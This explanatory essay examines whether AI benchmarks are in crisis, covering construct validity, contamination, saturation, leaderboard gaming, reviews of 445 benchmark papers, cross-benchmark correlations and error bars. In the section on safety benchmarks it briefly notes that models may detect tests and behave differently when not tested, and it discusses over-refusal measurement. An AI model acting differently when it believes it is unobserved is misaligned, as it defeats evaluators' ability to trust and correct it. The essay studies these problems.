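# Is There a Scientific Crisis in AI Evaluation? Weak Benchmarks and the Incentives Behind Them

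## What is an AI benchmark, and who says its science is in crisis?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Most current benchmarks test large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model gets a score, usually the percentage of answers it got right. Since 2025 many researchers have said that these scores rest on weak science, and some of them call the situation a crisis, though they mean quite different things by the word.

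### From a word problem to a ranking

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, is simple enough to show all the parts. An invented problem in the same style:

> A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 29 of the rolls and then bakes 15 more. How many rolls does the baker have?

The solution takes three steps: 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 29 = 19, and 19 + 15 = 34. The problem and its answer, 34, make up one item of the benchmark.

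Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and use GSM8K as an example. The phenomenon is the ability being studied, here multi-step mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. The task is what the model does, which is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is the rule that turns an answer into a mark. GSM8K uses exact match, which means a program extracts the final number from the model's text and compares it with the answer key. If the correct answer is 34, a model that writes 33 gets no credit, even if its only mistake was in the last addition. A model that writes "thirty-four" may or may not get the point, depending on how the program is written.

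A model's score is the percentage of benchmark items it gets right, so a model that gets 940 of 1,000 items right scores 94%. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score, and the best score so far is called "state of the art". If that score is 94%, a model with 943 correct answers would become the new state of the art, whether or not a three-item difference is meaningful.

Some leaderboards have no answer key. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, which began at UC Berkeley. Visitors send a prompt to two anonymous, randomly chosen models and vote for the reply they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those used to rank chess players. Chatbot Arena is not strictly a benchmark, since visitors make up the tasks, but it often comes up in arguments about benchmarks because companies compete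 to rank high on it as they do on benchmarks.

The 94% score describes performance on 1,000 word problems, and it takes some argument to get from there to a claim about the phenomenon, such as "this model can reason mathematically". As Bean and colleagues point out, GSM8K's makers attribute the difficulty of their problems to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A model that fails the baker problem may have misread "15 more", planned the steps badly or subtracted wrongly, and exact match gives all of these the same zero. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator for the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues would prefer to have that built into the benchmark, because otherwise one tester supplies a calculator, another doesn't, and the scores differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

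Researchers use a proxy like this mostly because the alternatives are worse. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that asking a model some questions and forming an impression is neither scalable nor scientific. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives three reasons for using benchmarks. Nobody can try a system on every input it will meet, so testers need a well-chosen sample. A fixed metric also removes the tester's subjective judgment, which decided the outcome in older proposals such as the Turing test, where a judge converses with a hidden machine and guesses whether it is human. And an explicit number lets researchers keep the methods that raise it and drop the ones that don't. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks this is partly why AI has got as far as it has with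 rather little theory.

### How a score can mislead

Five terms cover most of what can go wrong, and each is easiest to see in a made-up failure.

Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence of the ability its makers say they are measuring. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to work out whether a questionnaire really measured something like personality. Suppose a company builds a multiple-choice test of legal judgment and accidentally makes the correct option the longest one nearly every time. A model could then score 90% by always picking the longest option, without knowing any law.

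Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a teacher posts the baker problem online with its solution, and an AI company's software later collects the page along with billions of others. A model trained on those pages answers 34 from memory, even if the problem is changed to give the baker 5 trays. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

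A benchmark reaches saturation when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Suppose five companies' models all score between 98.9% and 99.3%, and most of the remaining "errors" come from wrong answers in the key. Their ranking then depends largely on which models happen to give the same wrong answers as the key. GSM8K is close to this condition. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* mentions a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro, a far stronger model than any that existed in 2021, still regularly gets wrong. The question is something of a trick, probably by accident, and people get it wrong too.

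Reproducibility means getting the same result again from the same data, code and model. Suppose a laboratory reports 94%, but an outsider who runs the laboratory's script on the same model and items gets 88%, because someone at the laboratory changed a setting by hand and never recorded it. Many settings can vary, including whether the prompt contains worked examples. Testers used to put several before the real question to show the model what kind of answer they wanted. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* reproduces one such prompt, which ends with a question about apples in a cafeteria. Later, models learned to answer without examples, and a model's score with them may differ from its score without them.

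Replicability is a stricter standard than reproducibility because it requires reaching the same conclusion again with new data or a new study. Suppose a paper concludes that telling models to check their work makes them better at arithmetic. The result is reproducible if anyone who reruns the paper's code gets exactly the same numbers. But if a second team writes 1,000 new word problems, tries the same instruction and finds no improvement, the conclusion has not replicated.

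Nguyen makes a similar distinction, using the terms "results" and "inferential" reproducibility. Nguyen considers results reproducibility in AI fairly good when researchers do the work properly, because they can copy and share code, data and models, unlike physical lab equipment. Even so, reimplementing the same learning algorithm can change its performance a good deal. Conclusions about which method is best are even less reliable, and researchers often revise them when they widen the experiment.

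### Who relies on the scores

Companies announce new models with tables of benchmark results. Andrew Bean, lead author of *Measuring what Matters*, says benchmarks "underpin nearly all claims about advances in AI" (Oxford Internet Institute, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, 2025). Kearns observes that researchers mostly report a benchmark result in their papers as if it were the same thing as the capability. Buyers who cannot test every model use the rankings to draw up a shortlist. Investors use them too, and Willison wrote in 2025 that billions of dollars of investment were being judged on Chatbot Arena scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk".

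### Where the talk of a crisis came from

Journalists and researchers were complaining about benchmarks well before the phrase "evaluation crisis" caught on. In July 2024, The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* reported that many popular benchmarks were designed for much simpler systems and were old enough that newer models could have been trained on them. Their makers had often scraped the questions from Wikihow, Reddit and trivia sites, and some had paid gig workers to write questions about ethics. These complaints concern validity and contamination. In *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, the language-technology researcher Sebastian Ruder used the phrase "benchmark crisis" mainly to mean that models were outgrowing their tests. The field had come to rely on a handful of benchmarks, including GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. There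 were signs that models had overfitted even to these, doing better on familiar items than on new ones of the same kind.

The phrase that stuck, "an evaluation crisis", came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI with a very large following among AI engineers. He used it in a post on X in early March 2025, writing that he no longer knew which metrics to look at. He had turned to "vibe checks", which means trying a model out and seeing how it feels, but had come to distrust those too, because the samples are tiny and it is easy to find what one expects. He summed up, "I don't really know how good these models are right now." *Evalet* (2025), a paper about a tool for inspecting model outputs, quotes much of the post in its reference list.

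The rest of the argument appears in TBPN Digest's *AI evals in crisis, Grok voice mode* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show from 3 March. Karpathy reviewed the tests that engineers had relied on, including MMLU, the software-repair benchmark SWE-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and judged that each had either run its course or become a target. AI companies were mining Chatbot Arena's prompts, running many private tests on it and training on its ranking data. The crisis Karpathy described was therefore partly saturation and partly gaming. His short post described one practitioner's own disorientation and included no data, and much later writing relies on it more heavily than that justifies.

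The talk show's own commentary on the phrase made a claim that Karpathy had not. According to TBPN Digest, the only metric that matters is whether consumers switch from one company's app to another's. That metric would show which product is popular, but not whether a model can do a particular job or is safe.

In the same month, Laura Weidinger and colleagues used "crisis" in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) to describe public confidence in AI, not the tests themselves. They believed this crisis already existed and warned that the field could worsen it by continuing to produce static benchmarks that go out of date within months. In their account, a mature science refines its instruments over time.

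The phrase then moved into academic work on measurement. Kearns has a section headed "The evaluation crisis", which credits Karpathy and then fills the term with rather different contents: contaminated data, companies gaming leaderboards, wrong answers in the key, and models whose scores shift when someone rewords a question or changes the names in it. Kearns finds the situation paradoxical. Models look superhuman on test after test while the list of faults in the tests keeps growing. The remedy Kearns proposes comes from psychology, where researchers combine many imperfect measures to estimate an ability that none of them captures alone. (This works to the extent that the measures have different faults. Averaging ten contaminated tests gives a contaminated average.)

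Kearns was also the second author of *Measuring what Matters*, published in November 2025, and the thesis supervisor, Adam Mahdi, was one of its senior authors, so the Oxford group's use of the same word is probably not a coincidence. Bean and colleagues open their web page about the paper with the question "Is there a scientific crisis in AI evaluations?", then report that very few of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed are rigorous. They use "crisis" to mean mainly invalid tests, along with a lack of statistics. The peer-reviewed paper uses milder wording, with "prevalent gaps" in its conclusion, and the university's press release calls the problems fixable.

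Press coverage made the claim stronger still. In *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*, Computing reported that hundreds of the most widely used tests were "deeply flawed". Bean and colleagues had found weaknesses in nearly all the benchmarks they reviewed, but the magazine added "most widely used". The researchers used keywords to select their sample from the proceedings of six research conferences, and they acknowledge that this may leave out influential benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

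Other critics care less about what benchmark questions measure than about whether the results can be trusted. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Is Broken*, want evaluation to work more like a supervised exam, with sealed tests and a stock of questions that examiners keep renewing. Their concern is integrity, which is separate from validity because even a perfectly secure exam can ask the wrong questions.

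Karpathy returned to the subject in December 2025 with a more general argument, one that makes cheating harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy admitted to a "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks" and blamed a training method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Benchmarks with answer keys suit this method because a program can easily check the answers. "Training on the test set is a new art form," Karpathy wrote, but a company need not use a single GSM8K item. It can generate a hundred thousand similar word problems, train on those and raise its GSM8K score. By the usual definition nothing is contaminated, and the model really does solve the problems. But the score is then good evidence of skill at that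 kind of word problem and much weaker evidence of mathematical ability in general.

People who build benchmarks tend to worry more about running out of hard ones. Epoch AI, a research group that makes several benchmarks, argued in the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that saturation, when every leading model passes a test, is less alarming than it looks, partly because AI can speed up the writing of new tests. The argument has some merit, since a saturated test may have measured well for years. Saturation becomes a scientific problem when people replace old tests in a hurry and nobody checks the new ones. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, is more worried about the supply of new tests. Raising a score is expensive, but the field knows how to do it far better than it knows how to make a meaningful benchmark for the strongest models. In October 2026,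 Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduced Moritz Hardt, who wrote a new book on benchmarks, as someone who believes they are fundamentally broken but can still be fixed.

### The claims inside the word

"Crisis" combines claims that need different evidence, so a reader could accept some and reject others. One claim is that the measures are invalid, for example that a high GSM8K score is weak evidence of mathematical reasoning. Testing that claim requires examining the items closely and comparing the scores with other signs of the same ability. Another claim is that scores are noisy, which is a statistical question. Even a completely valid test with only 50 items would rank two similar models more or less by luck, since another 50 items might have reversed the order.

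The only way to test the claim that published results do not replicate is to repeat the studies. Results could fail to replicate even if every benchmark were sound, for instance if researchers ran many comparisons and published only the ones that came out well. Results from poor benchmarks could also replicate, because a bad test can give the same misleading answer every time.

The remaining claim is that researchers, leaderboard operators and AI companies gain more from a new test or a higher score than from checking an existing test, so known faults go unfixed. Gaming falls partly under this claim and partly under validity. Bean and colleagues and Hardt think the faults can be fixed, but whether anyone fixes them depends more on this claim than on the other three.

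## Do benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they cannot measure anxiety or intelligence directly. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what psychologists should investigate about a test before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the committee's main new idea, construct validity, and critics of AI benchmarks now borrow heavily from the paper.

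### Checking a test against something else

Some tests are easy to check because their scores can be compared with an outside result. A university can give applicants an entrance exam, wait a year, and compute the correlation between their exam scores and their grades. Cronbach and Meehl call the outside result a criterion. When the criterion comes later, as the grades do, a strong correlation is evidence of predictive validity. Similarly, a hospital could give twenty AI models a medical licensing exam and then have doctors grade the discharge letters the models draft over the next six months. If the models with the highest scores wrote the worst letters, the exam would have no predictive validity for that job, even if its questions were hard.

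A benchmark has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark made only of such problems does not show how well a model handles larger numbers.

These checks are of little use for an ability like "reasoning", which has no later result to compare scores with and no agreed list of parts. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to write down what such an ability should be related to, and then test those relations. They called the set of expected relations a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). If a benchmark measures mathematical reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other mathematics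 tests, and changing the names in a problem should not change their scores. Each prediction can fail, and confidence in the test grows as more of them hold.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske named two of these predictions convergent validity and discriminant validity. Kearns illustrates both with mathematics benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing agree, so a model that is above average on MATH, a collection of competition problems, should also be above average on FrontierMath, which is much harder. Discriminant validity means that tests of different things agree less than tests of the same thing. If MATH scores followed scores on a geography quiz as closely as they followed FrontierMath scores, there would be little reason to call the ability behind the MATH scores mathematical.

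Psychologists themselves often fail to meet the standard of validation that AI researchers are being held to. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Can a test stand for "general" ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that AI researchers are mistaken when they present a dataset as a measure of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" in general. They compare such datasets to a museum that Grover visits in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but it has rooms for only some things, such as carrots and things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

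They begin with the history of benchmarks. In the 1980s, researchers at IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA promoted shared tests for practical jobs such as speech recognition and machine translation. For a job like translation, anyone can ask whether the test sentences resemble the ones people will want translated. Later researchers kept the format of a fixed dataset and public competition but applied it to abilities not tied to a particular job. Without a specific job to determine what belonged in the dataset, its makers mostly used the data they could get.

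GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is one of their two main cases. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly on practical grounds such as licensing and awkward file formats. The few tasks they kept are all in English and do not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, such as handling negation or working out what a speaker means in context. The other case is ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China.

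Such details get lost when scores are reported outside the research paper. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had beaten humans on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

A finite test can still measure something broad, though, as exams and opinion polls do. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them because there is a defined population and a method of drawing people from it. Raji and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that benchmark makers have no such population. No one has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so benchmark makers can't draw a fair sample from it, and the average score depends on which tasks people happened to propose. An average also combines tasks that need different levels of accuracy. They quote the machine-learning researcher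 Kiri Wagstaff, who says that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while a person deciding which mushrooms to eat needs 99% or better.

Raji and colleagues want researchers to keep using benchmarks, but only for specific, well-described tasks, and to study broader abilities in other ways. Adding more tasks to GLUE would not satisfy them, because the larger set would still cover only a limited range of tasks.

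### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers check validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. Many of these introduced a new technique and used benchmarks only to show that it worked, so the team screened them with GPT-4o mini, which left 522. A total of 29 human experts then removed another 77 and answered a long questionnaire about each of the remaining 445 papers.

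The screening seems to have worked reasonably well. In a random sample of 50 papers that people also sorted by hand, the model kept eight of the nine relevant papers and two irrelevant ones.

In 78.2% of the papers, the benchmark's makers defined the phenomenon they wanted to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. The makers gave some evidence of validity in 53.4% of the papers, and in 16.0% they used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

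Of the 78.2% of benchmarks that defined what they measure, only 52.2% used a widely accepted definition, which comes to about 41% of all the benchmarks. The other 59% had either no definition (22%) or a contested one (37%). This doesn't mean that all of their makers did something wrong. People disagree about what "harmlessness" is, for instance, and a researcher who picks one meaning and states it has done about as well as anyone can. But for most of the benchmarks, two careful readers could accept the same score and still disagree about what it measured.

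The questionnaire also showed that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a person's question into a working database query. In 27.0% of cases, the makers took at least some items from whatever datasets were easy to obtain. Only 35.2% of the papers compared results with those from other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is the simplest check of convergent validity.

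Among the 53.4% with evidence of validity, the quality of that evidence varied widely. Some makers built their tests from real programming work, while others only suggested that their design captured what users want better than earlier designs did.

### Reviewing the review

Bean and colleagues had two reviewers independently code each paper in a random sample of 46, and published how often the reviewers agreed. They summarise agreement with a version of kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by picking answers at random. For a yes-or-no question, kappa is twice the rate of agreement minus one, so agreement on 75% of papers gives 0.5. The mean kappa over 30 questions was 0.524, which they call moderate, but agreement varied widely from question to question.

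| What the reviewers judged | Result | Pairs who agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the makers define the phenomenon? | 78.2% yes | 54% | 0.073 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of definitions | 49% | 0.317 |
| Do the makers offer evidence of validity? | 53.4% yes | 54% | 0.305 |
| Do they compare results with similar benchmarks? | 35.2% yes | 61% | 0.220 |
| Do they give a human baseline? | 32.4% yes | 80% | 0.610 |
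| Do their claims fit the scope of their definition? | 96% yes | 93% | 0.854 |

The best-known results are among the least reliable. Two experts reading the same paper agreed only 54% of the time even on whether it contained a definition. If each had said "yes" at random to 78% of papers, they would have agreed on about 66%. The sample is small, so the true agreement rate could be higher, but the 78.2% is clearly uncertain, and the 59% calculated from it is more so. The review's appendix also counts 225 contested phenomena and 203 with an agreed definition, which roughly reverses the split in the main text. If the appendix is right, the 59% becomes about 63%.

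The 16.0% figure for statistics has no published measure of agreement, but it is probably more reliable than the others because an error bar is easier to recognise than a definition.

The last row of the table shows that reviewers nearly always found a paper's claims to be within the scope of its definition, and that they agreed closely with one another. This suggests that much of the overclaiming happens later, when people other than the benchmark's makers quote the score, as with DeBERTa.

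Most papers had one main reviewer, whose answers a second person sorted into standard categories without independently reviewing the paper. The sample also stops in 2024 and leaves out companies' unreviewed benchmarks. Each paper counts equally, however widely its benchmark is used. The percentages therefore describe what academics publish about benchmarks, which may differ from the few dozen tests that appear in company announcements.

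Bean and colleagues' review covers what benchmark makers report, so a benchmark whose makers never mention validity may still be a good test. GSM8K, their own example, falls short on several of their recommendations, since its makers did no error analysis and kept no test items secret. Bean and colleagues still conclude that it is "a generally valid benchmark" for grade-school mathematics questions. They are more doubtful when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. To learn whether a test is valid, someone has to look at how models score on it.

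### Do tests of the same thing agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models, from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of these test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and the other 39 test aspects of safety, such as bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers labeled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured. They then compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the benchmarks measure what their makers claim, those with the same label should correlate highly (convergent validity), and those with different labels should correlate less (discriminant validity).

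The researchers dropped eight benchmarks early. Four were saturated, and on the other four the ranking depended on how models formatted their answers. One of the latter was bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles. The researchers told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 wrong. A final percentage doesn't distinguish this kind of error in the instructions from poor reasoning by the model.

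Among the remaining 48, safety benchmarks with the same label often gave inconsistent results. Correlations between pairs of bias tests, and between pairs of refusal tests, were frequently near zero or negative. The average correlation between tests of the same thing was 0.29 higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks.

They did badly on the other one. Leaving summarization aside, two capability tests with the same label agreed no more closely on average than two with different labels, with a difference of zero to two decimal places. A "reasoning" benchmark ranked the models in about the same order as a "knowledge" benchmark did.

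Desai and colleagues checked this against individual answers using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one version that gave each model a single ability across both and another that gave it a separate ability for each. They then tested how well each version predicted answers left out of the fitting. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better. The accuracy measure runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Separate abilities improved it by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks.

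The method can detect real differences, and it supports at least one distinction in safety testing, the one between refusal and over-refusal. Over-refusal tests measure whether a model turns down harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process. Researchers invented them because a model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. Refusal and over-refusal rankings had an average correlation of −0.42, and treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of labels.

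A defender of benchmarks could argue that when capability tests all agree, together they are measuring the general ability that Raji and colleagues said no dataset can capture. Human intelligence tests agree in a similar way. But newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, which would produce the same pattern, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this overall strength from specific abilities. Their labels are also broad. "Reasoning" covers word problems, law-school admission puzzles and filling gaps in tables, so two tests with that label may have little in common. They also normally limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves most models no room to write out any working. Under that limit, a reasoning test may well become closer to a knowledge test.

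The disagreement among safety tests can also be interpreted in more than one way. The Apgar score for newborn babies adds up five signs, such as pulse and breathing, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together. Bias may be similar, since a model could treat people fairly in hiring questions but unfairly in medical ones. Desai and colleagues therefore decline to call the safety tests badly built. Even on the most charitable interpretation, a company that reports results from one bias benchmark has covered only one kind of bias.

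The effect they found for test format is harder to excuse. When they used both label and answer format to predict how closely two benchmarks would agree, format had about twice the weight of label (0.275 against 0.138). When they sorted formats only by whether another language model graded the answers, the effect of the label disappeared. Among bias tests, a benchmark's gender score agreed much more closely with its own race score than with another benchmark's gender score. Much of the agreement between these rankings therefore seems to come from how the tests were built.

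The researchers repeated their analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for those released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups, and several were stronger among the newer models.

### A bias test that rewards spotting the trick

BBQ, a multiple-choice test for social bias, shows how a sensible-looking item can measure the wrong thing. In one example from Desai and colleagues, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong, with the options John, Maria and "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable" because the passage gives no information about strength, but a model that relies on a stereotype may choose John.

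A model that has no view about men and women may also lose marks on a bias benchmark if it reads carelessly and assumes that every question has an answer. A strongly prejudiced model that has learned to spot questions with missing information will choose "not answerable" and get full marks. Its prejudice might show up only in a different task, such as writing a reference letter.

Accuracy does not show whether a model's mistakes follow a stereotype. Two models could each get 90 of 100 such items right, with one model's ten mistakes all following the stereotype and the other's split evenly for and against it. Both would score 90%, though only the first shows any sign of bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies report accuracy more often. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

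The scores fit this account. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). An earlier statistical study of a different set of models also grouped BBQ with reasoning tests. The comparison is a little unfair, because the other bias benchmarks barely correlate with one another and so don't form a coherent group that BBQ could belong to. It is safer to conclude that BBQ accuracy reflects general competence than that it measures reasoning in particular.

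DecodingTrust-Fair, another fairness test, has a different flaw. Models must predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from a list of facts that includes race and gender, and they lose marks if their predictions differ between groups. A model with more accurate information about real income inequality may therefore score worse. On WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. A low score could therefore mean either that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it refuses to share it, and the two have very different implications for misuse. Scores are even harder to interpret when models can detect that they are being tested, because they may behave differently when they don't detect a test.

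### Estimating the ability behind the scores

Kearns applied the idea of combining many imperfect tests in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. The model uses public leaderboard scores for 4,395 openly available language models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard. This collection of puzzles includes detecting sarcasm, following shuffled objects and naming shapes from drawing code.

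The usual method in psychology is factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus some error:

> score = weight × ability + error

The error term absorbs the quirks of a single task, such as a confusing instruction, that would otherwise affect the ability estimate. When Kearns applied this method to the leaderboard, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns noticed that the factor rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that determine a model's size, and suspected that it mostly reflected size.

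The structured model therefore adds a second step, in which size helps to determine each ability:

> ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

It also lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve, because they start near the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%. With both changes, three substantial factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks that need some feel for meaning, such as sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of several steps. Kearns interpreted the factors this way after seeing the results, rather than predicting them in advance.

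Kearns argues that the general factor was an illusion created by model size. This may go too far, because larger models could be more able in general, and a valid measure of general ability would then rise with size.

In a more demanding check, Kearns left out one of the 19 tasks at a time and used the abilities estimated from the others to predict the strongest scores on it. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for the best existing method and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. The structured model beat the best existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks. But the improvement over that method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task, which gives a person's activities during a day and asks when they could have done something else. Kearns reports the test result but still writes that the structured model "outperforms"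 the alternatives.

The 4,395 models also provide less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would, because they represent only 64 architectures. An earlier team working with the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice puzzles from one collection, so their shared format could account for some of the agreement between them, as it did in the comparison of 56 benchmarks. The method also requires each model's size, which the companies behind the best-known closed models generally do not disclose.

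## How much of a benchmark score is error?

Even a perfectly valid benchmark gives scores that are partly error. A score depends on which items the benchmark's makers picked and how the testers set up the software. Some answers in the key may also be wrong, and the model may have seen the items before. A standard formula estimates the error from the choice of items, and most of the field's statistical advice is about that error. The other three sources are harder to quantify, and rerunning the test does not remove them.

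### The luck of the draw

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks readers to imagine that a benchmark's items came at random from an endless supply of similar ones. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For items marked right or wrong, it is

> standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. About 95% of the time, a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would get on the whole supply.

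GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, has 198 items. A model that gets 85% of them right has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way. Another model that scores 82% could easily be just as good.

A year of AIME has only 30 problems. For a model that gets 27 of them right, or 90%, the same calculation gives a margin of about 11 points. That puts the top of the range at an impossible 101%, which shows that the formula is unreliable here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* that with fewer than a few hundred items, the usual method gives error bars that are too small, often dramatically so. The Wilson interval, a common alternative for small samples, runs from 74% to 97% here.

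Nobody drew GPQA-Diamond's items at random, and Raji and colleagues' complaint that benchmarks have no defined population to draw from applies here too. The standard error covers only the chance variation that would remain if the items were a random sample. Whether that variation matters depends on the question being asked. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that it doesn't matter for a driving-theory test with a published list of questions, or for a set of famous open problems, because only those particular items are of interest. Most benchmarks are meant to tell us about more than their own items, yet only 16% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review used any statistics of this kind to compare models.

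### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose models A and B take the same 1,000 items, and A gets 800 right and B gets 830. Someone who sees only the totals has to allow for chance in both scores, which gives a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points on the difference. B's 3-point lead is within that margin, so it could be due to chance.

The item-level data may allow a firmer conclusion. Suppose both models are right on 735 items and both are wrong on 105. Those 840 items do nothing to separate the models. On the other 160, B alone is right on 95 and A alone on 65. The margin on the difference now shrinks to 2.5 points, and the same 3-point lead is statistically significant. In general, as Miller writes it,

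> variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the two models tend to miss the same items, which they usually do, so the added precision requires no extra test items. Miller gives an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon wins on MATH by 2.5 points and loses on two other tests by 3.1 and 2.7. The MATH result is the only one of the three that luck can't easily explain, because MATH has 5,000 items, though a casual reader would pick Dreadnought for winning two of the three tests.

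The choice of items is only one source of chance in a score. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang, who works at Meta, calls this prediction noise. Testers can reduce it by having the model answer each item several times and averaging the marks. The table gives Wang's estimates for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, for two typical models that each solve about half of them.

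| Method of comparison | Smallest gap that is statistically significant |
|---|---|
| Totals only, one answer per item | 11 points |
| Totals only, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Item by item, one answer per item | 8 points |
| Item by item, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging helps so much because prediction noise is usually larger than the noise from choosing items when testers compare models item by item. Wang found this across a very large number of model pairs. With one answer per item, the standard error of the gap between two models was about the same as the standard error of a single score, so readers who have only the total scores can still estimate it. For a model that solves 80% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points could be luck.

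Direct measurements on that test give similar results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts at its tasks by three models. A score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run a researcher used. Even with the temperature set to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word, the standard deviation between runs stayed above 1.5 points. Attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of the text and then led to different solutions. An improvement of 2 or 3 points, measured from one run of each system, may therefore be due to chance, even if nobody picked the best run.

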